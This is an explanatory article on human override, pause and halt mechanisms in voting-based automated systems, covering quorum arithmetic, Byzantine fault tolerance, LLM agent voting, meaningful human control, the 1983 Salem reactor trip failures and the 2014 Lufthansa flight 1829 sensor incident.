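# Human override and halt mechanisms in consensus-based automated decision systems

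## What automated consensus is, and what a human can do to it

Many systems that must not fail use several components to do the same job. Aircraft compare redundant sensors, reactors compare protection channels, and blockchains count the votes of many computers. In automated consensus, once a set number of these components agree on a decision, the system carries it out without further human action. Engineers call the required number the quorum and write it as k of n, for example 2 of 3. Human override and halt mechanisms are the switches, waiting periods and emergency powers that let a person stop or replace such a decision. Their value depends on whether the person can act before the decision becomes irreversible and whether the intervention improves the outcome.

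### Three systems that vote

Sensors are the oldest case. If three gauges measure the pressure in a tank and a relief valve opens when two of them read above the limit, one broken gauge can neither open the valve nor keep it shut. Lamport, Shostak and Pease wrote in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that the only way they knew to make a reliable computer, apart from building intrinsically reliable circuits, was to have several processors compute the same result and take the majority. The method assumes that all working processors start from the same input, which is hard to arrange because two working processors that read a clock just as it advances can get different times.

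A blockchain is a ledger of transactions copied across many computers. A validator is a computer entitled to check proposed transactions and vote on which enter the ledger next. A smart contract is a program stored on the ledger that runs whenever a transaction calls it, and it often controls money. It can read only data on the ledger, so it needs a service called an oracle to add outside facts, such as a share price or an election result. If the oracle reports a wrong price, every validator will agree on the wrong payout.

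The newest case is a group of language models answering the same question. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three models work on a mathematical problem whose right answer is 13. Their first answers are 17, 17 and 13. A system that stops at the first 2-of-3 majority returns 17. If the models exchange their reasoning first, one of them changes its answer to 13, which becomes the majority. Unlike an aircraft's sensors, the models can influence each other's answers in this way, so a majority in one round may be gone in the next, and when the system decides is partly a design choice.

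### The arithmetic of a vote

Let each of three components err in 1% of cases, and let the errors be independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. A 2-of-3 vote fails if exactly two components err or if all three do. With p for the error rate of a single component, any given pair errs while the third is right with probability p²(1 − p). There are three such pairs, and all three components err together with probability p³. The vote therefore fails with probability

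3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³,

which for p = 0.01 comes to about 0.03%. Three mediocre components make one rather good one, at least on paper.

Voting components can also make a shared error, one that several make together because of a common cause, such as a calibration fault in a whole batch of gauges or a forged invoice given to three models. If such a cause misleads all three components in 0.1% of cases, the vote's failure rate rises from about 0.03% to about 0.13%. More than three quarters of the failures then come from the shared cause, even though it is ten times rarer than one component's ordinary mistakes. Adding more components barely helps. A 3-of-5 vote cuts the failure rate from independent errors to about 0.001%, but the total stays just above 0.1%.

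*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) derives the general form of this limit. In its model, each member's judgement combines a common factor with noise of its own, and ρ measures how strongly the common factor correlates the members. If each member is right with probability p (now the accuracy, and above one half), the error rate of a majority vote never falls below Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), its value for infinitely many members, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For members who are right 80% of the time and a correlation of 0.5, this minimum is just under 12%, compared with 20% for one member alone. Li and Hai also found substantial correlations between real language models, so the limit matters in practice.

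Changing the quorum changes which mistakes the system makes. Suppose three components each approve or reject a proposal, and each is independently wrong 1% of the time. If all three must approve, the system passes about one bad proposal in a million but rejects almost 3% of good ones. If one approval is enough, it passes almost 3% of bad proposals and rejects about one good one in a million. Li and Hai show that the stricter rule becomes preferable as wrongful approvals become more harmful. However, a stricter rule does not protect against an error that all the components share, which passes a unanimity rule as easily as a majority rule.

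### Byzantine quorums, and who can block

The faulty components described so far give everyone the same wrong answer, but real faults can be worse. Lamport and colleagues describe a failing input unit that puts a marginal signal on a wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. Engineers call a fault Byzantine when the faulty component may behave in any way at all, including sending conflicting information to different recipients. The name comes from the story Lamport and colleagues used to present the problem, in which generals around a besieged city must agree on a plan by messenger, but some of the generals are traitors.

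One traitor among three generals is enough to prevent reliable agreement. If a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander ordered a retreat, then either the commander gave two different orders or the other lieutenant is misreporting. The first lieutenant cannot tell which, because the messages are the same in both cases. More generally, when messages lack unforgeable signatures, a system needs at least 3f + 1 components to tolerate f faulty ones, so more than two thirds must be sound.

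*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) turned this into a method fast enough for ordinary computer services. It also explains why n must exceed 3f. A system that must not wait forever has to proceed after hearing from n − f components, because the other f may be dead. But the silent ones may only be slow, in which case f of those that answered could be faulty. The sound answers must still outnumber the faulty ones, so n − 2f must exceed f. In the paper's protocol, a component executes a request only after it holds 2f + 1 matching commitments. Any two groups of that size, drawn from 3f + 1 components, share at least f + 1 members. At least one of these is sound, and a sound member does not commit to two contradictory orders.

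With f = 33, there are 100 components, and 67 must agree before anything happens, so 34 can prevent a decision by withholding their votes. This matters for human intervention because the operators of 34 machines can stop the system without any special switch, but they need 33 more machines to make it do something else.

Castro and Liskov's protocol guarantees two properties as long as no more than f components fail. Safety here means that the copies behave like a single machine carrying out one request at a time, so working components never act on contradictory decisions. Liveness means that every request eventually gets a reply. A blocking minority removes liveness but leaves safety intact, and a human who halts the system does the same deliberately. Neither property guarantees a correct answer, since three models can agree on 17 and return it even when 17 is wrong.

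The construction also depends on machines failing independently. Castro and Liskov recommend that each machine run different code and a different operating system, under a different administrator. In a passage quoted in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2015), a blog summary of their paper, they concede that the method cannot mask a software error present in every copy. The usual remedy is to have separate teams write their own versions of the program. Another blog summary with the same title, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), expresses scepticism about this remedy because developers tend to make similar mistakes in similar tricky places.

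### Four ways to intervene in one payment

A hypothetical company has three language models check every outgoing payment. If at least two approve, the payment goes to the bank, which holds it for 30 minutes before sending the money. One morning the models vote two to one to approve a €40,000 payment to a supplier whose account number changed the day before.

If the treasurer halts the system, execution stops for the €40,000 and everything else in the queue, and nobody has yet decided whether the company owes the money. A pause is a halt with a set condition for resuming, such as a fixed time or a phone call to the supplier. With a veto, the treasurer cancels only this payment, after the vote and before the bank releases it, while the rest of the queue continues. An override replaces the automated decision with a human one. The treasurer might send the €40,000 to the old account number, or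 release a payment that the models had refused.

These powers require different amounts of knowledge. A suspicion is enough to justify a pause, but a treasurer who overrides the vote has to know the right answer, or at least be more likely than the models to get it right. A mistaken override can also do more damage, because it can send money to a thief when the models had rejected the payment, whereas a mistaken pause makes some suppliers wait. It therefore makes sense to give the powers to different people. For example, the company might let any clerk pause payments but reserve the override for the treasurer. Whoever holds such a power is its trigger authority, and the part of the system it affects is its scope. Here the veto applies to one payment and the halt applies to all of them.

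How much harm a halt does depends on the state it leaves the system in. Payments can usually wait a few hours, so a halted payment system is in a safe state, one in which waiting does little or no harm. An aircraft in flight has no such state. Someone or something must keep flying it, so the crew can switch off the automation only by taking over its work.

### The time a human has

The bank's release of the money is the point of no return, the last moment at which a halt or an override can still prevent the harm. An intervention succeeds only if

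time to detect + time to decide + time to execute < time to the point of no return,

with all the clocks starting when the vote falls.

In the example, the one dissenting vote triggers a message to the treasurer, which she reads after 6 minutes. She takes 12 minutes to phone the supplier, and the bank needs 5 to process a cancellation, so the veto takes effect after 23 of the 30 minutes available. If the supplier's line is busy for another 10 minutes, the total is 33 and the money is gone, even though nobody made a mistake. She can avoid this by pausing the payment before she decides whether to cancel it. Deciding to pause takes perhaps one minute, so the pause takes effect after 6 + 1 + 5 = 12 minutes, and she can call the supplier while the money is still in the account. A pause postpones the point of no return, which is the main reason to have one as well as a veto.

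Without the bank's waiting period, a human would not have time to intervene. Ruan and colleagues timed three commercial models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that the fastest needed 1.3 seconds per round, the middle one 4.4 and the slowest 15.2. A 2-of-3 quorum can form as soon as the second answer arrives. If the action followed at once, the human would have about 4.4 seconds from the question and none after the vote. Ruan and colleagues' serving system also cancels the remaining work once it has a quorum, which saves time and computing cost. They do not discuss how this could weaken oversight. The slowest model's answer may be the only dissent, and in the payment example the dissent alerted the treasurer.

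Designers also have to choose the default on silence, which is what the system does when the human it has asked does not answer in time. In the generals problem of Lamport and colleagues, a lieutenant who receives no order retreats. The lieutenant can establish that no order is coming only by waiting for a fixed period, so a default always needs a deadline. In the company's system, the payment goes through if the treasurer does not answer. Holding the payment instead would protect the €40,000, but it would also leave suppliers unpaid whenever the treasurer could not be reached.

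### Meaningful human control

A human who has a switch and enough time to use it may still have little control. What is missing is usually called meaningful human control, a term from the debate on autonomous weapons. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on legal controls over weapons, is an early statement of the idea. The British government had promised that the operation of weapons would always remain under human control, but its own military doctrine described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its sensor data as a small technical step, and as legal if the system respected the laws of war. Article 36 replied that a human always sets some parameters of a mission, so a promise of "human control" in that sense rules nothing out. It demanded human control over each individual attack, with adequate information about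 the target and its surroundings, a positive act by a human operator to start the attack, and accountability for the result. Article 36 (2015) added that control has to be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

The phrase came into wide use before its definition was settled. UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, observed that people had begun to use it without the words "individual attacks", so that it could refer to whole weapon systems, their critical functions or single strikes. The same question of scope arises for every voting system, because a human may control each decision or only the machine that makes the decisions.

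The most influential philosophical account of meaningful human control is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They observe that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person can influence some part of the process yet lack the information, options or capacity to affect the part that matters morally. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

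The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Good results alone do not prove that it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies perfectly, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The test is therefore whether the system's behaviour would change accordingly if the facts or the reasons were different. For the three payment models, the treasurer's reason is that the company should pay what it owes. If the models approve whatever looks like a tidy invoice, all three will approve a tidy forgery, which is one way a failure of tracking becomes a shared error. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) also distinguishes reasons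 close to the act from more distant ones. A system can follow the instruction to pay today's invoices perfectly and still fail the longer-term purpose of keeping the company solvent.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Neither group satisfies the condition, because the same person must have both kinds of understanding.

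Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state that a system can meet both conditions for meaningful human control and still serve bad ends, so human intervention does not necessarily improve the outcome. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* makes a more practical engineering criticism, that the concept offers too little explicit guidance on safety-critical systems. Tracking and tracing do not tell a designer how long the bank should hold a payment.

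### Approval beforehand, or supervision

Engineers say a human is "in the loop" when that person approves each action before the system takes it, and "on the loop" when the person supervises a system that acts by itself and intervenes if something looks wrong. Laws that require human oversight, such as the European Union's AI Act, have to address which kind they require.

Both arrangements have advocates in the weapons debate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that critics such as Peter Asaro believe an operator must always make a decision shortly before each attack. Mark Roorda argues that careful planning under NATO's targeting procedures can be enough, even if no human is involved at the moment of the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, because a person can control an outcome from a distance in time and space. However, they doubt that commanders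 working under present procedures understand the weapons well enough for such planning to be enough in practice.

The arrangements differ more sharply in timing than in philosophy. Under prior approval, the system waits for the human, who therefore has no deadline, provided that waiting is safe. Under supervision, the system proceeds unless the human intervenes in time. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* argues that involving a person guarantees nothing if the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities. Good design can reduce the time an intervention takes. In one scheme for partly automated cars, examined in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), drivers take control almost instantly by turning the steering wheel, though they still need time to notice the danger.

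Prior approval is labour-intensive. If the company makes 2,000 payments a day and a proper check takes two minutes, checking them all takes 67 hours, or more than a full day's work for eight people. An obvious compromise is escalation, in which the system passes only some decisions to a human, for instance those on which the three models disagree. If each model makes independent errors 1% of the time, they disagree on about 3% of payments, or some 60 a day, which take two hours to check. These include nearly all the cases in which independent errors make the majority wrong, but voting already handles independent errors fairly well. Escalation misses the errors that voting cannot handle, those in which a common cause misleads all three models, because the vote is then unanimous and the payment never reaches the treasurer. If such errors affect 0.1% of payments, the company makes two a day.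 To find them, somebody has to check a sample of the unanimous decisions too, or compare those decisions with evidence that the models did not use.

Supervision also begins before the moment of intervention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an airliner's collision avoidance system, to which pilots defer by default in split-second emergencies. Pilots can override it, and there are rules for when to do so, for example when the other aircraft's pilot is plainly ignoring the system. Van den Hoven argues that the pilot must check before the flight, or have others check, that the equipment will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and did not, he may be responsible for a collision he could not prevent once in the air. If he did his part but still could not act because of the equipment, responsibility may pass to the people who designed or maintained it.

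## A reactor shut down by vote and by hand: Salem, 1983

Twice in February 1983, the automatic system at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey correctly signaled the reactor to shut down, but the signal had no effect. Both times, the operators had to shut the reactor down with a hand switch, which worked because it used an electrical part that the automatic signal never reached.

### From a measurement to a falling rod

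A reactor stops when its control rods, which absorb neutrons, enter the core. In a pressurised water reactor such as Salem 1, electric drives hold the rods above the core, and the rods fall in when the drives lose power. Engineers call this rapid shutdown of the whole reactor a trip or a scram.

The decision to trip begins with several channels that measure the same quantity, such as the water level in a steam generator, where heat from the reactor boils water for the turbine. Each channel votes for a trip if its reading is beyond a fixed limit. Logic circuits count the votes and, once they reach a quorum, typically 2 of 3 or 2 of 4, send the order to the trip breakers. According to *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a risk analysis by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Salem 1 had two such breakers in series on the line that fed the rod drives, so opening either one would drop the rods.

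The design leans towards shutdown when something breaks. The utility loses some electricity sales in a needless trip but could lose the reactor if a trip is missed. The automatic system ordered a trip by cutting the current to a coil in each breaker, so a severed wire had the same effect as a vote to trip. For computer-based systems, the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) recommends that a channel with a dead instrument go into the tripped state automatically. The channel then counts as a vote for shutdown, and only one more vote is needed. An operator can instead bypass the channel, which turns a 2-of-4 vote into a 2-of-3 vote.

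### Two failures in four days

On 25 February 1983, Salem 1 was starting up, at 12% power, when the water level in a steam generator fell to the trip limit. The protection system sent a trip signal, but both breakers stayed closed. The operators then shut the reactor down by hand. An early NRC notice put the delay at about 30 seconds, and the NRC later gave it as 25. The utility, Public Service Electric and Gas, reported no damage or injuries.

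An NRC team arrived the next day. Dircks (1983) told the agency's commissioners in *Salem Restart Evaluation* that the team's questions led the utility to re-read a computer printout of an earlier shutdown, on 22 February, which showed that both breakers had failed then too.

On that day the reactor was at 20% power when the plant lost one of its internal electrical lines, and with it control of the water supply to the steam generators. The shift supervisor ordered a manual trip. The operator pulled the handle off the switch by mistake, put it back and tripped the reactor about 3 seconds after the automatic trip had failed. The utility's investigation focused on why the operators had tripped the plant. Nobody noticed that the breakers had not responded to a valid signal, and the utility restarted the reactor without a working automatic shutdown.

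By shutting down the reactor themselves, the operators had hidden the fault. When a person halts a system at almost the same moment the automation should have, the outcome looks the same whether or not the automation worked. Only the record can show the difference, and on 22 February the operators had cleared the panel that showed which signal had come first.

### What took 25 seconds

Dircks's account suggests that the delays of 3 and 25 seconds differed because of when the crews began assessing the plant, not because one crew was quicker. On 22 February the electrical line failed 20 seconds before the water level reached the trip limit, so the crew was already assessing the plant when the automatic order came. They tripped the reactor about 23 seconds after the trouble began. On 25 February the crew started its assessment only when the order came. In both cases people needed between 20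 and 30 seconds to work out what was happening and decide.

The operators spent much of that time confirming an alarm that was the result of a vote. They did not routinely act on the panel that displayed the protection system's demands without first checking the gauges for the affected quantities. They had some reason for this, since neighbouring alarm panels had given trouble before. When NRC staff visited the control room, at least ten indicators on the panel for the protection logic seemed to have burnt-out bulbs. The room had more than twelve different alarm sounds, although the recommended maximum is nine. The tile marking the first trip signal glowed pink among white ones. In interviews, operators could not say whether a certain red light meant that the system had ordered the breakers to open or that the breakers had opened. On 25 February they took about half an hour to recognise that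 the protection system had failed.

The NRC staff judged the response reasonable for people with that training, and required a new procedure. Operators must now trip the reactor as soon as the panels show a demand for a trip, without first evaluating the state of the plant. The operator is now a second way for the vote to reach the breakers, and no longer judges whether the vote was right. That is probably the better use of a human when the action is as safe as a trip. But the operator adds little protection if the system fails to demand a trip, unless he is also watching the gauges.

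The NRC staff sampled five trainees' test papers and found that only one listed the procedure's seven steps correctly. The utility then committed to having every licensed operator perform the steps in order, in the control room or a simulator, before the reactor restarted.

### The same latch in both breakers

Either of two devices could open each breaker. The undervoltage coil holds a latch in place while current flows through it and releases the latch when the current stops. The shunt coil opens the breaker when it receives current. At Salem, the automatic shutdown signal went only to the undervoltage coils, whereas the hand switch operated both kinds. The latches stuck in both breakers, so the breakers opened only when the hand switch activated the shunt coils.

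The vote worked correctly, but two breakers of the same design then failed to carry it out, so more sensors would not have helped. The NRC's risk model puts the chance that a given breaker fails to open at 0.15%. If the two breakers failed independently, both would fail about twice in a million demands. However, the model assumes that once the first breaker has failed, the second fails in 19% of cases, since whatever disabled the first may have disabled both. This gives about 3 double failures in 10,000 demands, over a hundred times as many. Errors shared between voters raise the risk of a wrong vote in the same way.

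The NRC staff concluded that the latches had worn mainly from a lack of lubrication and proper maintenance. The utility had no maintenance procedure for the breakers and had done no preventive maintenance on them since they were installed. The breakers were also missing from the master equipment list that its employees used to decide whether a job needed safety-grade quality checks.

The NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072* records two earlier failures at the neighbouring reactor, Salem 2, of one trip breaker in a test in August 1982 and of another during a real trip on 6 January 1983. Each time the other breaker was in working order, and in January it shut the reactor down. After the January failure, the utility cleaned and lubricated the undervoltage devices at Salem 1 as well, supervised by a representative of Westinghouse, their supplier. Both Salem 1 breakers opened properly on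 20 February, two days before they failed.

More frequent testing is not a clear remedy. The NRC blamed the January failure on infrequent operation, which had let dirt build up in the device, but at Salem 1, NRC staff listed operating the breakers more often than the design intended among the likely causes of wear. The utility had also been operating the breakers through their shunt coils, which confirmed that a breaker could open but not that the automatic signal would open it.

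The NRC's *Failures of the Undervoltage Trip Function of Reactor Trip System Breakers* (1983) also reported breaker failures at two reactors at San Onofre in California. The agency had learned of these failures that March.

### What the regulator required

In July 1983 the NRC sent its requirements to all operators of power reactors. According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, reactors made by Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox had to send the automatic trip order to the shunt coil as well, and their operators had to treat that coil as safety equipment. The shunt coil had shut Salem down, but until then NRC regulations had not required it to meet that standard, and the plant's safety analysis had given it no credit.

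Utilities also had to analyse every unscheduled shutdown before restarting, and record enough data to diagnose its cause and check that the safety equipment had worked. Such a review would have exposed the failure of 22 February. They were also required to test each trip mechanism separately while the plant was running, so that a working shunt coil could no longer hide a sticking latch.

In June 1983, according to minutes published by the NRC, W. Kerr asked the agency's task force how a diverse shutdown system would cure a failure that the task force itself had blamed on poor maintenance and poor management. The question was fair, since a utility that neglects one coil can neglect two. But the coils work on different principles, so the same neglect need not disable both, and in February 1983 it did not. Sending the automatic order to both coils has made automatic shutdown more reliable, but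 the hand switch no longer has a coil to itself and so adds less. It now serves mainly as a way around faulty voting logic.

The NRC's model gives a rough idea of how much the switch reduced risk before the change. The NRC estimated a 0.23% chance of core damage for each of the two events, assuming, as is standard, that operators fail to trip the reactor by hand in one case out of ten. Without any manual trip, the chance would have been ten times higher, or 2.3%. The tenfold reduction depends on the one-in-ten assumption, which is a default value and not based on observations of the Salem crew.

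### Rules for the hand switch

American regulators had required manual switches long before Salem. Regulatory Guide 1.62, issued by the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC, 1973), describes an acceptable design as one that lets the operator start each protective action as a whole from the control room. The AEC objected to the argument that separate switches for individual components would be enough because they need the least equipment. It said this approach left out essential steps, such as starting supporting systems and putting them in the right sequence.

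The guide also recommends that the manual and automatic routes share as little equipment as possible, preferably only the final actuation devices and the machinery they move. No single failure in either route or in the shared equipment should prevent the protective action. Once started, the action should run to completion.

IEEE 603, a later standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, keeps these principles. The NRC's reviewers look for "seal-in" features, circuits that hold a protective order in place until the action is complete, even if the signal that triggered it disappears. They also check that a computer failure cannot block the manual start. The NRC (2012) cites a clause requiring that manual control over equipment such as pumps and valves not defeat the manual start or the protection against single failures.

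Operators may bypass a protective function to prevent an unnecessary action, for example when the plant's operating state makes the function irrelevant. But the system has to remove the bypass automatically when conditions change, and the NRC specifies that the operator shall have no role in its removal.

Salem exposed a gap in these rules. The 1973 guide let the manual and automatic routes share final actuation devices, which include trip breakers. A hand switch that only cut the current to the undervoltage coils would apparently have met that preference, but it would have failed on both days. The single-failure rule would not have caught the problem either, because the sticking latches were two failures with a common cause. The 2018 edition of IEEE 603 is broader and directs designers to address common-cause failures that could defeat a safety function. The NRC's *Guidance for the Power,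 Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), a draft for public comment, would leave them considerable freedom in how they do it. The NRC revised Regulatory Guide 1.62 in 2010, partly because, according to its staff, the original did not deal with digital systems.

### How much time an operator needs

Under IEEE 603, protective actions are automatic unless the designer can justify leaving them to a person. The justification depends largely on time, because a safety analysis may rely on operators only if they can be expected to act before it is too late.

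The time an operator needs has proved difficult to quantify. A working group of the American Nuclear Society produced a first draft of criteria in 1973, based on operators' response times. According to the NRC, the criteria state that the data are inadequate. The NRC (2007) still listed acceptable operator action times among matters needing clarification for digital protection systems.

The restart review at Salem compared the time operators would have to act with the time they would need. In the worst case, the steam generators lose their water supply and the reactor does not trip. Dircks reported that the pressure in the cooling system would still stay within its design limits if somebody tripped the turbine within about 90 seconds. NRC staff walked through the procedure in the control room and found that an operator could do everything necessary there in under 30 seconds, leaving about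 a minute to spare.

However, the operators in a walk-through know what is coming. On 25 February, the real crew took 25 seconds to reach the first step. If the procedure had then taken them the full 30 seconds, they would have finished after 55 seconds, with 35 left. That is still enough, but a detached switch handle or an argument could use up much of the remaining time, and one operator had questioned whether tripping the turbine was appropriate at all.

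The timing was also lucky. Both failures happened during start-up, at no more than 20% power, when the relief valves could have limited the pressure. The NRC noted that above 25% power, in unfavourable core conditions, the pressure might have exceeded 3,200 pounds per square inch (about 220 bar), the limit used in its analysis.

### Starting a shutdown and stopping one

Together, the rules mean that a human may always start a shutdown but may not easily stop one. This makes sense for a reactor trip, because starting one by mistake does little harm, while stopping one by mistake could be disastrous. Two accidents from the years before Salem show the limits of this principle.

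On 28 June 1980, operators at Browns Ferry in Alabama started a manual scram, but 76 of the reactor's 185 control rods stayed partly withdrawn. After a second attempt six minutes later, 59 were still partly withdrawn, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*. Browns Ferry has boiling water reactors, in which water pressure drives the rods up into the core from below. The water the rods displace flows into two discharge volumes, one for each side of the core. One volume had a blocked drain and could not take the water, so the rods on that side stopped partway in, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *When Never Isn’t Quite Long Enough*. Water drained slowly between attempts, which let the rods move a little further each time, until the third or fourth attempt dislodged the plug.

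The operators at Browns Ferry had full authority to start the shutdown and a working switch, but this did not help much because manual and automatic orders depended on the same plumbing. A seal-in circuit can keep a shutdown order active, but it cannot drive in a control rod blocked by trapped water. At Salem, the shared breakers at least contained a second coil. The authority to start a shutdown is only as effective as the equipment that the manual and automatic routes share.

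The accident at Three Mile Island is a good argument for making protective actions hard to stop. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Pennsylvania nuclear plant stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace it. The operators saw a high water level in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the cooling system's pressure, and concluded that the system was too full. They throttled the pumps, and part of the core melted. The automatic decision had been right, and overriding it made the outcome much worse.

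A flat prohibition would not work for cooling, though. Dropped rods can stay where they are, but emergency pumps keep adding water, and somebody eventually has to turn them down. The NRC's guidance makes a similar distinction for failing equipment. Trip functions should normally fail in the tripped state, but for many of the functions that start cooling and other emergency systems, the safe choice is to leave the equipment as it is.

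An operator therefore needs the power to reduce emergency cooling, and the useful way to restrict that power is to specify the evidence required before using it. The Salem crew looked for confirmation before taking a step that was safe even if the alarm was false. At Three Mile Island, where a mistake could destroy the core, the crew cut the flow because of a misleading level reading.

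## Two wrong sensors outvote a right one: Lufthansa flight 1829, 2014

On 5 November 2014, the flight controls on Lufthansa flight 1829 from Bilbao to Munich worked as designed but carried out a wrong vote, whereas at Salem the breakers had failed to carry out a correct one. Two sensors had frozen at similar readings and outvoted the correct one, so the aircraft, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, lowered its nose against the pilots' commands and lost about 4,000 feet. The pilots could not correct the vote. They ended the problem 55 minutes after it began by switching off one of the units that took part in the vote.

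### How an Airbus guards against a stall

The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the wing. A larger angle gives more lift until the airflow breaks away from the wing and the aircraft stalls.

An A321 measures this angle with three heated vanes that turn with the airflow. Each vane feeds its own Air Data Reference unit (ADR), which passes a corrected value to the flight control computers. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's federal bureau of aircraft accident investigation, the computers compare each value with the average of all three and reject any ADR whose value is too far from it. As long as ADRs 1 and 2 both pass, the computers then use only those two in their calculations.

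The comparison works well against a single bad sensor. If two vanes read a and the third reads a + d, the average is a + d/3, which is 2d/3 from the odd reading and d/3 from the other two. The odd vane therefore always reaches the rejection limit first, even when it is the only one still working.

The pilots fly with sidesticks, which send electrical signals to the computers. A control law is the set of rules the computers use to turn those signals into movements of the control surfaces. Normal law includes every protection against dangerous manoeuvres. Alternate law, a fallback mode, keeps only some of them, and direct law has none. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the system drops to alternate law if two air data computers fail and to direct law if all three do.

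In normal law, the stall protection uses two limits called Alpha Prot and Alpha Max. Once it is active, the position of the stick commands an angle of attack instead of a manoeuvre. Releasing the stick commands Alpha Prot, and pulling it fully back commands Alpha Max, the highest angle the pilot can command, which is still below the angle at which the wing stalls. Both limits fall as the Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, rises.

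### Eighty-eight seconds

The aircraft took off in rain at 07:48. At 07:56, as it climbed towards 20,000 feet in air at −35 °C, sensor 1's reading stopped at 4.2°. A minute later, sensor 2's stopped at 4.6°. For several minutes this had no effect on the flight.

Shortly after 08:03 the commander saw the Alpha Prot band on his speed display rising unusually fast. The display converts the angle limits into speeds, so a rising band suggests that the aircraft is running out of speed. The co-pilot, who was flying, reduced the climb from about 800 to 500 feet per minute to let the aircraft accelerate. This would have helped if the aircraft had really been short of speed, but the higher Mach number lowered the Alpha Prot angle further, towards and then below the frozen readings.

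At 08:03:52 the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot. With the autopilot on, the protection activates only when the measured angle of attack exceeds Alpha Prot by 1°, but in manual flight it activates at Alpha Prot itself. Alpha Prot was 4.2° and the measured angle was 4.5°, so taking manual control activated the protection. The co-pilot also pushed the stick forward briefly, and the nose kept dropping after he stopped because the computers were lowering it to bring the measured angle down to 4.2°. The reading was frozen, so it stayed at 4.5° as the nose dropped.

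The co-pilot gradually pulled the stick back over 15 seconds, up to three quarters of its travel. The nose still dropped from 4.5° above the horizon to 3.5° below it, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after disengaging the autopilot, he said the aircraft was hardly responding. The commander took over and pulled the stick fully back, and the nose began to rise. By 08:05:20, 88 seconds after the autopilot went off, the aircraft was flying level at about 27,000 feet.

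The commander's pull worked because holding the stick fully back commands Alpha Max. That limit was 5.8° when the protection activated, and although it had fallen since then, it was evidently still above the frozen reading of 4.5°. Had the aircraft accelerated until Alpha Max fell below the frozen reading, no stick position would have been enough.

The computers did not reject ADR 3, the one with the working sensor, until 08:04:54, about a minute into the descent. Until then they had accepted it, but this made no difference because they were calculating with the other two.

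### The search for a switch

The commander had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. The crew could not re-engage the autopilot. They also could not relieve the load with the trim, which normally holds the nose in place, because the active protection limited how far it could move nose-up. They confirmed that their speed readings were correct by checking them against the handbook's values for pitch and engine power, but the handbook had no procedure for their situation. They reset the two computers that calculate the speed limits on their displays, one after the other, without success.

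At 08:11 the aircraft automatically sent the three angle-of-attack values to Lufthansa's maintenance staff. The crew wrote to the technicians at 08:24. At 08:31 the crew described the constant pull on the stick and passed on a fault message, "PH6 AOA3", which pointed to the third sensor. The technicians suggested looking up the three angles on a cockpit terminal and, if necessary, switching off ADR 3. At 08:36 the crew switched it off. They saw no change, because the computers had already rejected that unit, and switched it on again.

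The fault message had drawn everyone's attention to the sensor that disagreed, but that sensor was correct. A discrepancy report identifies the component in the minority, so a person who acts on it without further evidence is only repeating the system's majority vote.

At 08:52 the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen and might be reporting too high an angle. They advised switching off ADRs 1 and 2, and warned that this would put the aircraft into alternate law. Five minutes later they added that switching off ADR 2 alone might be enough. At 08:59 the crew switched off ADR 2. The aircraft went into alternate law, the protection ended, and the commander no longer had to pull. The autopilot and automatic trim worked again, and the aircraft landed safely at 09:49.

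According to the summary of *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, the crew switched off two units, but in the BFU's chronology only ADR 2 is off at the end. The confusion is understandable, because by then the computers were using neither ADR 3, which they had rejected themselves, nor ADR 2, which the crew had switched off.

### Overriding a vote by removing a voter

The crew could not declare sensor 3 correct from the cockpit and leave the rest of the system unchanged. They could only remove units from the vote until too few remained for normal law. Bypassing a reactor channel leaves a smaller vote in place, but removing one more unit on flight 1829 ended the protection and returned control of the nose to the pilots.

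The crew's action left the error in place. ADR 1 stayed on with its sensor still frozen, but it could no longer push the nose down. The action also left the aircraft without stall protection for the rest of the flight.

To get that far, someone had to connect the falling nose with the angle of attack, work out that the two sensors in agreement were wrong, and know which cockpit switch would override them. The pilots were poorly placed to do this. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* recounts that, after that accident, the French investigation bureau, the BEA, observed that pilots of the aircraft involved had no direct display of the angle of attack. On flight 1829, the technicians were on the ground, connected to the crew by a text link. They had the three values from 08:11 but reached their diagnosis 41 minutes later. The BFU does not explain the delay, though the crew first wrote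 to them only at 08:24.

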